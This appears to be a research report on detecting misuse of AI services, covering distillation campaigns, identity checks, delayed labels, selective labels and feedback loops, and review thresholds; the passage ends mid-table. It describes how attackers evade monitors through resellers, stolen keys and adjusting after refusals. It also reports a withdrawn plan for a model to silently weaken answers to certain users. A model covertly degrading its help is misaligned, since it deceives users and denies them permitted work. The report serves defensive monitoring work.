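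### Why ordinary users set the limit

Ordinary users can appear coordinated without meaning to. Hundreds of students ask about the same homework before a deadline, and a company's software sends nearly identical requests from several accounts. Each week, some group of honest users has the highest coordination score of all the honest groups. If the monitor may raise a false alarm in only 1% of weeks, its threshold must be above that top score in the other 99%. The monitor will miss any campaign that scores below the threshold, however harmful it is.

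A better algorithm can't always help. Suppose that a group of honest users who behave exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction π of weeks. The monitor can't tell the two apart, so it flags the honest group as often as it would flag the campaign. Its false alarm rate, α, must therefore be at least π times its chance of catching the campaign, which gives

chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

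If such a group appears in one week in ten and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time.

Honest groups like this include teams that evaluate models, which send standard test questions, sometimes from several accounts. When Khilar simulated such a team with three or ten accounts, one of the monitors raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. Services that forward real customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, may be even harder to catch, because their traffic could match ordinary traffic exactly. Khilar did not simulate such a service, and one that forwarded only the most valuable requests might still stand out.

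The limit also changes over time. On one measure, coordination among WildChat's ordinary users roughly doubled between the study's two periods, so a company would have to keep measuring coordination among its own users. In some of the larger populations with a low share of colluders, the monitor also picked out the wrong accounts, even though the true group of colluders would have scored above the threshold. Better search methods might prevent some of these errors.

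WildChat is a rough substitute for a company's records. Many people can share one network address, the conversations come from a free chatbot rather than from paying business customers, and Khilar left out accounts with fewer than ten requests a week, where a patient attacker would hide. But Khilar wrote down predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed.

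The study's most practical result came from combining the monitor with linkage. Khilar supplied 30% of the colluding accounts, which a company might identify through a shared card, and a search for accounts that moved in the same direction recovered 96–100% of the whole group. Real results would be worse, because Khilar set the thresholds knowing the answers and gave the search the size of the campaign. Even so, a company with a few confirmed accounts has a much easier job than one with none.

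### What an identity check adds

Qian reports that in April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic says its systems can trigger this check when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. This is a step-up check, which requires extra proof only in cases that look risky.

People can pass such a check on someone else's behalf. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the verification. Qian learned this from informal conversations and desk research, so nobody knows how common it is. There is also no quoted price for a stand-in who will pass Claude's check. The nearest comparison for price is Worldcoin, which registers people by scanning their irises, where sellers offered scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya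 for under $30.

The table shows what it would cost to replace a pool of accounts at the prices in these studies.

| What the operator buys | Price each | 5,000 of them | 25,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter account, 2012–13 | $0.04 | $200 | $1,000 |
| Phone-verified Google account, about 2014 | $0.085–0.50 | $425–2,500 | $2,125–12,500 |
| Phone-verified Facebook account, 2012–13 | $0.45–1.50 | $2,250–7,500 | $11,250–37,500 |
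| Iris scan of a recruited person | under $30 | under $150,000 | under $750,000 |

An identity check could thus raise the price of an account several hundredfold over the old Twitter price and still not stop a well-funded operator. At $30 each, 25,000 identities would have added about 2.6 cents to the cost of each of the 28.8 million exchanges alleged in June. The deterrent effect depends on the price of an identity divided by the number of exchanges it provides before a ban. If Anthropic had banned each account after 20 exchanges, the identities would have added $1.50 per exchange. An identity check is therefore most useful to a company that already detects abuse quickly.

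Expensive identities may also be easier to detect, because operators have a reason to reuse them. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) added simulated fake ratings to real Amazon reviews. They kept the ratings the same and varied how often each fake identity took part. With more reuse, the chance that their detection score was higher for a fake account than for an honest one rose from 50%, no better than guessing, to about 80%. Their method looks for accounts that keep appearing where a product's ratings are distorted. AI misuse may leave no such public trace, but the incentive to reuse an expensive identity is the same. Reuse helps detection only if the company remembers identities and limits how often each can be used, as Google does with phone numbers (Google, *Verify your account*).

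Checking identity only for suspicious accounts loses much of the benefit, because an operator whose account triggers the check can abandon it and open another with no more effort than an ordinary sign-up. To make returning harder, the company would have to check everyone at sign-up, which burdens honest users, or at least everyone who wants the riskiest capabilities, as trusted-access programmes do.

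The delay is usually short. Google accounts arrived within 24 to 48 hours, and Qian says a banned transfer station can be running again within hours. Sellers keep accounts in reserve, so a ban causes a long interruption only if it reaches those accounts too, as Twitter's purge did.

Someone Anthropic has banned can return through the resale market and pay less than before, because transfer stations sell access for as little as a tenth of the official price and don't ask for a passport. They give up privacy, since the operator can read everything, and they can be less sure that they are talking to Claude. An identity check therefore mainly hinders people who would otherwise have signed up again with their own phone and card. There may be many of them, judging by how many spammers never changed their methods, but no one has published the share of banned users who return through a reseller.

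Identity checks do little to stop someone using stolen access, because the real customer has already passed them. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

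## Getting labels when the truth arrives late or never

Most of the detectors described so far learned from examples already labelled as malicious or harmless. In live use, those labels arrive late, and some never arrive. The best studies of the problem come from banking, where customers eventually read their statements and report payments they didn't make.

### Fast labels and slow labels

Banks get fast labels from investigators' phone calls and slow ones from customers' complaints. After perhaps a month, they assume that any payment nobody has disputed was genuine. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues pointed out in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015) that most earlier research had assumed every payment had a correct label almost immediately.

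They argued that the two sets of labels describe different populations. Investigators' labels are recent, while customers' labels may be out of date by the time they arrive. Fraud can make up half or more of the payments that investigators check, but only about 0.2% of all payments. Because investigators check only the payments that the detector flags, a model trained only on their labels learns to separate frauds from honest payments that look like frauds, and it may do badly on ordinary payments.

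Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on a week of investigators' labels and another on 16 days of customers' labels, then averaged the two:

P(fraud) = ½ × P(investigators' model) + ½ × P(customers' model)

They compared this with a single model trained on both sets together. The data were real online card payments from 2013 and 2014, roughly 160,000 a day, of which about 300 were fraudulent. Each simulated day, the system flagged the 100 riskiest payments and received their labels immediately. It received all the other labels seven days later. In the 2013 data, 69.7% of the averaged models' alerts were correct, compared with 56.3% for the single model. In the 2014 data, the figures were 65.7% and 55.9%. The 700 fast labels had little influence on the single model because it also trained on about two and a half million slow ones.

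Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues repeated the test in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), using more than 75 million payments from 432 days between 2013 and 2015. This time investigators could check 100 cards a day and labelled all the recent payments on each. The table gives the results for 2014–15. The last column is the chance that the model rates a random fraud as riskier than a random genuine payment.

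| Labels used for training | Alerts that were correct | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | Ranking of all payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, separate models averaged | 77% | 37 | 94% |
| Investigators' only | 73% | 32 | 87% |
| Perfect labels for every payment in the past week | 63% | 30 | 96% |
| Both kinds, one model | 61% | 25 | 91% |
| Customers' only | 57% | 25 | 94% |

For the same number of phone calls, the separate models found 12 more stolen cards a day than the single model. They also beat a model with perfect, instant labels, which no real bank could have, although that model had fewer days of data to learn from. But the model trained only on investigators' labels was the worst at ranking payments in general, so these labels are most useful for choosing a short list of cases for people to review. A company that scores all its traffic and blocks automatically also needs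 labels from ordinary traffic.

The researchers also tried a 15-day delay. With labels that old, retraining a model daily on customers' labels helped very little. That model found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 checked in 2014–15, compared with 23 for a model trained once and never updated and 38 for the averaged models. In a separate test, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined months from different times of year to create a sudden change. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% for the averaged models and by 12.5% for the model that used only customers' labels.

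Real banks probably do somewhat worse than this simulation. Its delays were shorter than a month, and its investigators never made mistakes. Any fraud that both the bank and the cardholder missed also counted as a legitimate transaction in the training data and the final scores.

### How long a detector goes without an example

A simple model shows why the delay matters so much. Suppose that attackers switch to a new method every *k* weeks, that the first labels for it arrive after *d* weeks, and that retraining takes *r* weeks. The detector then has no example of the current method for this share of the time:

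share = (*d* + *r*) / *k*, up to a maximum of 100%

| Delay | New method every 5 weeks | Every 10 weeks | Every 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day for labels and retraining together | 3% | 1% | under 1% |
| 1 week for labels, 1 week to retrain | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| 4 weeks for labels, 1 week to retrain | 100% | 50% | 19% |
| 12 weeks for labels, 1 week to retrain | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If labels take four weeks, retraining takes one, and attackers change tactics every five, each retrained model goes into use just as its newest examples become obsolete. Faster retraining helps only a little. If attackers change tactics every ten weeks instead, a model trained on their current tactics is missing for 50% of each cycle. Cutting retraining from a week to a day lowers that share to 41%.

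The formula doesn't give the share of attacks that get through. A detector can recognise a new method that resembles an old one, and some attackers never change, as the spam archives showed. But a detector can rarely learn a new method from one example. Investigators' fast labels help only if the detector flags at least one case of the new method. Otherwise, the bank has to wait for complaints.

An AI company can shorten *r* by writing a new rule and generating its own training examples. Anthropic still needed about two and a half weeks to retrain Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier after Amazon found the gap. With a ten-week cycle, that delay would leave the classifier without an example for a quarter of the time, even if labels arrived instantly. Generating examples doesn't shorten *d*, because somebody first has to discover the new kind of misuse.

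### What an AI company has instead of a disputed payment

Reviewers' decisions on flagged conversations are an AI company's nearest equivalent to a bank's fast labels. A bank's slow labels eventually cover almost every payment, but an AI company has no close equivalent to these, only scattered evidence about a few users.

Some of the best evidence comes from other organizations, which see what happens after the text leaves the AI. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed a scam network in Cambodia, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offending on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic then found a user producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African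 Republic.

Security firms publish findings that a company can compare with its own accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups tracked by Proofpoint and Volexity. Someone had reportedly also used the email address behind one account to send phishing messages. Offenders sometimes provide the evidence themselves. In a second case study with the same title (2025), OpenAI connected its users to Russian-speaking criminal groups after they posted evidence of their work on Telegram. One man who used Claude to invent news for rural Bangladesh wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", a clearer statement of intent than a bank usually gets.

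Victims of scams seldom know which AI helped the scammer, but a customer whose API key is stolen may notice charges for requests they never made. An API key is a password that lets a program use the model. These unexpected charges are the closest thing AI companies have to a disputed card payment. Even so, one French-speaking hacktivist rotated through stolen keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own, and kept a campaign against European political organisations going for a month.

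Police can also ask a company about an account, but usually only after they have begun investigating a crime. Anthropic's September 2026 report does not attribute any of its discoveries to a police request.

Together, these sources produce few confirmed cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a total of just over 40 networks in the 20 months from February 2024, or about two a month. Each network can provide many messages to learn from, but they all show the habits of one group.

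### How long misuse ran

Threat reports seldom state when an operation began and when the company first noticed it. The table lists the clearest indications of this timing from 2025 and 2026. The extortion case is from The Japan Times (2025), the espionage case is from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, and the rest are from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

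| Operation | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reseller whose customers included virus researchers | Days | Tens of thousands of messages |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | About 3 weeks | Use of one stolen key |
| Researcher working on avian flu | Several weeks | Thousands of messages |
| Hacktivist with stolen keys | 1 month | The campaign |
| Data theft and extortion | About 1 month | Attacks on at least 17 organisations |
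| About 70 fake news sites | Roughly 6–15 weeks | Creation of fake commenting accounts to the first signs of coordination |
| Software for a drone swarm | At most about 15 weeks | Start of the work to the end of the period the report covers |
| Chinese state-sponsored espionage | 10 days | Detection to the end of the initial investigation and bans |

OpenAI gave no duration for the Cambodian scams or for the two Chinese influence campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

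These operations mostly lasted weeks or a few months, but the figures are too different to average. They also leave out operations that nobody has found, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table suggests. If attackers changed methods every ten weeks, labels took four weeks to arrive, and retraining took another two and a half, the detector would have no example of the current method 65% of the time.

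Suspicion doesn't always lead to a quick ban, either. Anthropic noticed signs of the fake news network on 11 September 2025, but the report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards. So the ban seems to have come at least 11 weeks after the first signs.

Some of the harm happens long before a label arrives. One ShinyHunters break-in went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, and one of the reseller's customers got a complete grant application for research on smallpox-like viruses in about an hour. A label that arrives weeks after cases like these can only help stop the next attempt.

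### What a reviewer's label records

A reviewer's label records a breach of policy, which may have little to do with harm. Even the reason for a ban can be misleading. Anthropic banned two researchers who had used Claude to design toxins, but only because they were in regions where it doesn't offer service. Its biology classifier had let most of their work through because Anthropic built it to stop novices from making known weapons. Both projects had largely medical aims, and Anthropic wrote of all the scientists in its biology cases, "We do not assert that they intended harm". If the company used those bans as examples of biological misuse, it would train the classifier to flag research on painkillers.

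Reviewers can also mislabel malicious use as harmless. A Chinese app studio advertised dating apps as fully human but used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on them, and at least 25,000 people chatted with those characters over two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play and nothing in it revealed the deception, so a reviewer who read only one would probably have labelled it harmless.

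A company also can't safely apply an operation's label to everything its members wrote. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian group that was building the drone software, but eight of them were used only for ordinary freelance work. A classifier trained with all nine labeled as weapons developers would learn mostly from that ordinary work.

Occasionally, the company learns the outcome. A group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and came back to Claude within hours to ask why it had failed. A post on a Russian state outlet's X account matched Claude's text word for word. More often, the company can't confirm what happened. Anthropic can't see an influence operation once it goes live, and OpenAI couldn't verify the losses that the Cambodian scammers discussed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that offenders may use several models for different parts of a job, so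 no provider sees the whole job.

A company can at least keep these judgements separate by recording which rule the user broke, which messages broke it, what evidence exists of intent or harm, and when that evidence arrived. It could then train the biology classifier on the messages that broke the biology rules and leave out bans for other reasons.

### Learning from confirmed and unlabelled cases

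All this leaves an AI company with a few confirmed offenders and a huge number of accounts whose purpose it doesn't know. Statisticians call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. The simplest approach is to treat every unlabelled account as innocent, as banks do with undisputed payments.

This approach can work if investigators are equally likely to catch every kind of offender. If they confirm a share *c* of all malicious accounts, whatever the accounts look like, then for an account with features *x*

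P(confirmed | *x*) = *c* × P(malicious | *x*)

A model trained to predict which accounts investigators will confirm then scores every account too low by the same factor. It still ranks the accounts correctly, and dividing the scores by *c*, the share of offenders that investigators confirm, corrects them. If investigators confirm a quarter of offenders and have confirmed 30, there are probably about 120 in total.

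But investigators aren't equally likely to catch every kind of offender. Suppose 100 accounts run scams and another 100 quietly hack. Other companies send plenty of tips about scams, so the AI company confirms 50 scammers but only two hackers. It has found 52 of 200 offenders, so *c* is 26%. Dividing each count by *c* gives an estimate of 192 scammers and eight hackers. The total is right, but the model now underestimates the risk from hackers by a factor of 13. The company has also trained it on 98 hackers labelled innocent. And a real company wouldn't know *c*, because it wouldn't know how many offenders it had missed.

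Dal Pozzolo and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to correct for the way their detector had chosen which payments investigators checked. They used a standard method that gives more weight to the kinds of payment that were less likely to be checked:

weight = P(checked) / P(checked | payment and its label)

The correction appeared to make the model worse. The share of correct alerts fell from 73% to 68% in the 2014–15 data and from 73% to 59% in the 2013 data. The riskiest payments were the most likely to be checked, so the formula gave the least weight to the frauds most important for training the model. The corrected model also used a different kind of decision tree, which may explain part of the fall. But the same method improved the results when the researchers chose which payments to label at random from those over €500, so that the choice didn't depend on whether a payment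 was fraudulent.

An AI company's confirmed cases resemble the investigators' labels much more than the random ones. They over-represent offenders who set off existing classifiers, brag on Telegram, or harm people on platforms that share tips. Blocking requests distorts the labels further, because nobody learns what the user would have done with the answer.

Time without a complaint is also weaker evidence of innocence for an AI account than for a payment. An undisputed payment becomes more likely to be genuine as the weeks pass, because the cardholder has had more chances to notice a problem. Nobody was going to dispute the avian flu researcher's requests, so a rule that marked accounts as innocent after two weeks without a complaint could have labeled much of that work harmless in the training data. A company could leave uncertain accounts like this out of its harmless examples and use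 clearly ordinary work instead, but the detector would then be trained on few borderline cases.

Positive and unlabelled learning is still useful for deciding which accounts investigators should review next, since they can correct a wrong score. It is a poor basis for automatic bans because a score based on confirmed cases partly measures how closely someone resembles the offenders the company already knows how to catch.

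## Preventing the detector from distorting its own evidence

A company uses its detector's past results to evaluate the detector and to train the next one. But the detector affected those results by blocking some people and drawing attention to others, and both attackers and honest users react to it. The results can therefore mislead the company even when every label is correct.

### Blocked cases have no outcome

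A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have come back for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this example to explain selective labels, outcomes we can observe only when an earlier decision allowed them to happen. Card payments have the same problem, since no customer disputes a blocked payment.

The missing outcomes of blocked payments can make a detector's performance appear to decay. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat describes a model that tests well and then blocks every payment with a score above 50. A year later, the company trains a new model in the same way, and it does much worse. Manapat attributes most of a drop this large to the first model, which had been removing the fraud it recognised from the data. Manapat says criminals do adapt too,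 which people often assume is the cause. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Manapat warned that a model trained on the remaining data will be biased towards this "residual fraud".

An AI company at least keeps the text of a blocked request, so a reviewer can still decide whether the request broke the rules without knowing what the user would have done next.

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which works where some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80. Researchers have an algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare how many of the remaining 80 fail to appear in court with how many of the strict judge's 80 do. The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges at random. An AI company could use contraction to compare a model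 with its human reviewers, but not with a classifier that applies one threshold to everyone.

### How flags lead to more flags

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. Officers then find crimes in the places they visit, and these go into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, each colour standing for a neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their one officer. They put it back, and add another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime.

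If an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the second neighbourhood's colour gradually takes over the urn until almost every patrol goes there. If the chances are equal, the urn settles on a split that depends on luck and its original contents, so the police never learn that the chances are equal. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the higher-crime area of the two 56.7% of the time, but the model eventually sent nearly all patrols there.

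The same thing can happen to an AI company's reviews. In a made-up example, a company reviews 1,000 accounts a month from two equally large countries. It divides the reviews in proportion to the misuse it found in each country the month before. The true rate of misuse is 11% in country A and 10% in country B. The reviewers choose accounts at random within each country and make no mistakes.

| Month | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Misuse found in A | Misuse found in B |
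|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 476 | 58 | 48 |
| 5 | 594 | 406 | 65 | 41 |
| 10 | 702 | 298 | 77 | 30 |
| 20 | 859 | 141 | 95 | 14 |
| 50 | 991 | 9 | 109 | 1 |

By month 10, the company finds about 2.6 times as much misuse in A as in B, although the true rate is only 1.1 times as high. The urn changes more slowly because it keeps every past discovery, but it eventually reaches the same result.

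The company can correct the error by dividing the misuse it finds by the number of reviews. In month 10 that gives 77 in 702 for A and 30 in 298 for B, or 11% and 10%. Ensign and colleagues did something similar by discarding discoveries more often in the area police visited more, which brought their simulations close to the true rates. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Outside tips would probably help an AI company even less, because it gets so few. The company also needs to keep a minimum number of random reviews in every group. With nine reviews a month in B, it would take a long time to notice that misuse there had doubled.

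A feedback loop can also form around a single account. Anthropic advises businesses that build on Claude to consider giving each user an ID, and to warn, throttle or suspend repeat offenders. Suppose two honest people do the same work, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of each person's conversations. One of them gets an early flag by chance, so the company lowers the threshold for that account and now flags 5%. Over the next 200 conversations, that person can expect ten flags and the other two. A reviewer who compared the totals would wrongly conclude that the first person was more suspicious. The company could avoid this by counting only flags that also meet the ordinary threshold.

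### What attackers learn from a refusal

Attackers can use a visible refusal or ban to adjust their next attempt, and these repeated attempts also affect the training data. One persistent person may leave a hundred blocked requests in the records, followed by one that got through unflagged. A model trained on those records would learn mainly from the failed attempts.

Manapat describes the same pattern in card fraud, where a thief whose payment fails may try the card ten times in a row. The solution is to treat the whole payment session as one event. An AI company could likewise count a series of linked attempts once, and have reviewers look at what the user did after the last refusal.

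Another option is to hide the response. In the Claude Fable 5 system card, Anthropic said it would subtly weaken answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models, and that the change "will not be visible to the user" (reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). AI researchers objected strongly, partly because of the effect on academic work. Within two days of the model's release, Anthropic told Wired it would make these safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

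Hiding the response would also have deprived Anthropic of evidence about some of its false positives, because honest users can't complain about a mistake they don't know about.

### When honest users change or leave

Honest people also respond to a detector. They may reword their questions or use another company's model, and this changes the population that the next detector learns from.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If *D*(*θ*) is the population that results from using model *θ*, a model *θ*ₛ is at a stable point when no other model would make smaller errors on the population that *θ*ₛ itself produces:

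*θ*ₛ = the *θ* with the lowest average error on *D*(*θ*ₛ)

At a stable point, retraining just gives the company the same model again.

One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With illustrative numbers, a forecast of 50% heads makes the true chance 70%. The forecaster retrains and predicts 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. Predicting 74% then raises it to 74.8%, and with further retraining the forecast and the true chance converge at 75%. However, a forecast of about 83% has the smallest average squared error. It is wrong, since the true chance is then about 77%, but it makes the coin more predictable.

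A misuse classifier could also improve its measured performance by changing who uses the service. Suppose 990 honest scientists and ten malicious people ask about viruses, and the classifier flags them all. Its precision is 1%. If half the remaining scientists leave each month and the malicious people stay, precision reaches about 40% after six months. The classifier hasn't caught anyone new, and a model retrained on this traffic would treat questions about viruses as very suspicious.

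Retraining doesn't always settle down, either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it reaches a single stable point if the error function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough, and if the population doesn't react too sharply to changes in the model. If *ε* measures that reaction, *γ* the minimum curvature, and *β* the smoothness (a larger *β* means less smooth), the last condition is

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

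*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes in a survey of later work that there is no guarantee if any of the conditions fails. Dalvi's simulated spam filter, for example, kept swinging between two levels of performance. A stable point can also be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable point has the largest average error of any model, once the population has reacted. So steady results after retraining don't prove that a company's classifier works well.

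The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same population. But users remember past restrictions, and a biologist who has moved to another service may not come back when the rules change. Nobody has published how many biologists left Fable 5 or learned to phrase their questions differently in the two months before Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

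Stripe's answer to selective labels was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, and wait to see which ones customers disputed. Each payment then counts for more than one, to represent similar payments that Stripe did block:

weight = 1 / (chance of letting the payment through)

Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments, where Stripe lets through 5% of those that score above 50.

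| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraud among them | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated total fraud | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The model's estimated recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%, and its precision is 80%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%. Stripe uses the same weights to train new models. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had poor results with a similar correction, but they had to estimate each payment's chance of getting a label, whereas Stripe sets that chance itself.

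Letting through a uniform 5% of flagged payments is wasteful because some are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends a higher rate near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, falling to perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. The company can then use the same records to test any number of new models or thresholds.

However, rare passes can make the estimates unstable. A payment with a one in 10,000 chance of getting through has a weight of 10,000, and Stripe's early estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window. The company also has to make one random choice for each payment session rather than for each attempt, because otherwise a thief could keep trying until one went through.

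### Misuse too dangerous to let through

Random passes make sense for card fraud because the losses are limited and somebody can repay them. Manapat suggests a risk team might set a budget of $10,000 a month for deliberate losses. No company can set such a budget for help with a biological weapon, whose victims would be strangers who never agreed to the experiment.

Even a small pass rate would be dangerous. If ten capable attackers each made one request and the company let through 5% at random, there would be a 40% chance that at least one got an answer. If the company made the random choice separately for each request, someone who asked 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. The company would also learn much less than Stripe does, because cardholders report fraudulent charges, but nobody would later tell the company which requests were malicious.

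If the company never lets these requests through, reweighting can't help, because the weight would be one divided by zero. Experts could instead read a random sample of the blocked requests. The company could also have the model finish some of the replies in a secure system, without sending them to the user, and judge whether they would have been harmful. This would measure false positives fairly well, but it wouldn't reveal what the users intended.

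*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. If experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, the method treats their decision as the label. This is reasonable when their agreement comes from expertise, but a model trained on these labels will also copy any mistake the experts share.

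Paid attackers provide another kind of evidence, since the company knows what they were trying to do, but they may not behave like real attackers. Anthropic says it can create artificial jailbreaks that resemble the ones it discovers and train a new classifier on them. This helps against known methods and close variants of them.

When Fable 5 passes a flagged request to a weaker model, the conversation can continue without the most dangerous help. The user's next questions may then show what they wanted. For misuse that does limited damage, such as spam or fake reviews, an AI company could reasonably copy Stripe and let a few borderline requests through.

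### Checking what the detector ignored

Letting blocked cases through helps measure false positives. To find the misuse that a detector misses, reviewers have to check a random sample of the traffic it didn't flag. This takes a lot of work when misuse is rare. If reviewers find nothing in *n* random conversations, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand clean reviews is consistent with misuse in as many as three conversations in every 1,000.

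Suppose a classifier leaves ten million conversations unflagged, and 100,000 of them have medium scores. The company reviews a random 1,000 of these and finds 20 cases of misuse. Each reviewed conversation represents 100, so the medium group probably contains about 2,000 cases. The company then reviews a random 1,000 of the 9.9 million low-scoring conversations and finds no misuse, but that group could still contain nearly 30,000 cases. To lower that upper limit below 2,000, the company would have to review about 15,000 conversations and find no misuse in any of them. Language models could do most of this reading, although they may miss the same things as the classifier. Random review also means looking at the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

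Two-stage systems have a similar problem. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on an efficient AI processor, points out that the stronger classifier receives only the traffic that the lightweight first stage flags. In Anthropic's 2026 design, that was about 5.5% of traffic. A random sample of the rest could be sent to the stronger classifier to find out what the first stage misses, and the extra work seems modest. A 1% sample would add about 17% to the stronger classifier's work, and a 0.1% sample would add less than 2%.

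### Running a new detector silently

In a silent trial, a new detector scores real traffic, but only the old one can block anyone. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its 2026 classifier this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The 0.05% refusal rate they report is the share of requests the system would have refused.

A silent trial can find obvious mistakes before they affect anyone. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day, a rule against repeated text misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then raised no flags for 26 days. The fix seems to have stopped the false alarms, but the lack of flags is not evidence that the monitor would catch a real problem.

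Silent trials can't show how people will react to the new detector. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, they measure the new detector's errors on the population that the old one produced. A flag rate of 0.05% could rise or fall once users start to see the new detector's refusals. The trial also misses the rest of any conversation that the old detector cuts short. The most useful cases to review are those where the two detectors disagree.

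### What AI companies have disclosed

The public record shows that Anthropic runs silent trials. According to a policy passage archived by ConductAtlas, the company will also regularly update its classifiers with data from later monitoring, incident response and its bug bounty programme. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its safety reasoner separately from the conversation to avoid delaying replies, so it can collect some evidence without first blocking the user.

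Neither company appears to have said whether it randomly lets through some requests it would otherwise block, even for minor misuse, or how many unflagged conversations it reviews. It is also unclear whether flags from accounts under closer watch carry the same weight in the training data as other flags.

Stripe's *How we built it* says that the company's fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Outsiders can't check this figure, and to calculate it Stripe had to estimate how many blocked payments were genuine. Anthropic's 0.05% figure required no such estimate because it includes every refusal, justified or not.

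## Choosing when to act, what to do and how to hear appeals

Once a detector flags someone, the company has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough to act on, and what to do. Banks make this choice whenever a payment looks odd, and they can usually estimate roughly what it would cost to block a legitimate payment or allow a fraudulent one. AI companies also have to weigh the risk of acting against a legitimate user against the risk of missing a malicious one, but they have to guess how much harm each mistake would do.

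### How sure a company needs to be

Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent user, and C_FN the cost of leaving a malicious one alone. (FP and FN stand for "false positive" and "false negative".) If the company acts, its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

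*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose blocking an honest payment costs a bank £5 in staff time and goodwill. The bank should then block a £45 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, and a £995 payment when it exceeds 0.5%.

C_FN should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If a banned user can return within hours through a reseller, a ban prevents little harm, so the company needs stronger evidence before it risks banning an honest person.

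The threshold also depends on what else the company could do. The costs in this table are invented.

| Response | Cost if the user is innocent | Cost if the user is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Ask for an extra check | 1 | 40 |
| Suspend the account | 20 | 10 |

If the company could only suspend people or ignore them, it should suspend anyone whose chance of being malicious is above 18%. If it can also ask for an extra check, it should do so when that chance is between about 2% and 39%, and suspend only above 39%. A company with a cheap check should therefore suspend fewer people.

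### When most flags are wrong

The rule requires *p* to be a real probability, and a detector's test results can badly overstate it. Magnet, the detector that keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained, had a precision of about 95% in its tests, but Isak and Dressman used a "balanced" set of 336 scenarios. Half of those were probably attacks, because the published percentages would then match whole numbers of cases exactly. The lower part of the table applies the same error rates to a million users, of whom 100 are malicious.

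| | Each session alone | Inventory (Magnet) |
|---|---|---|
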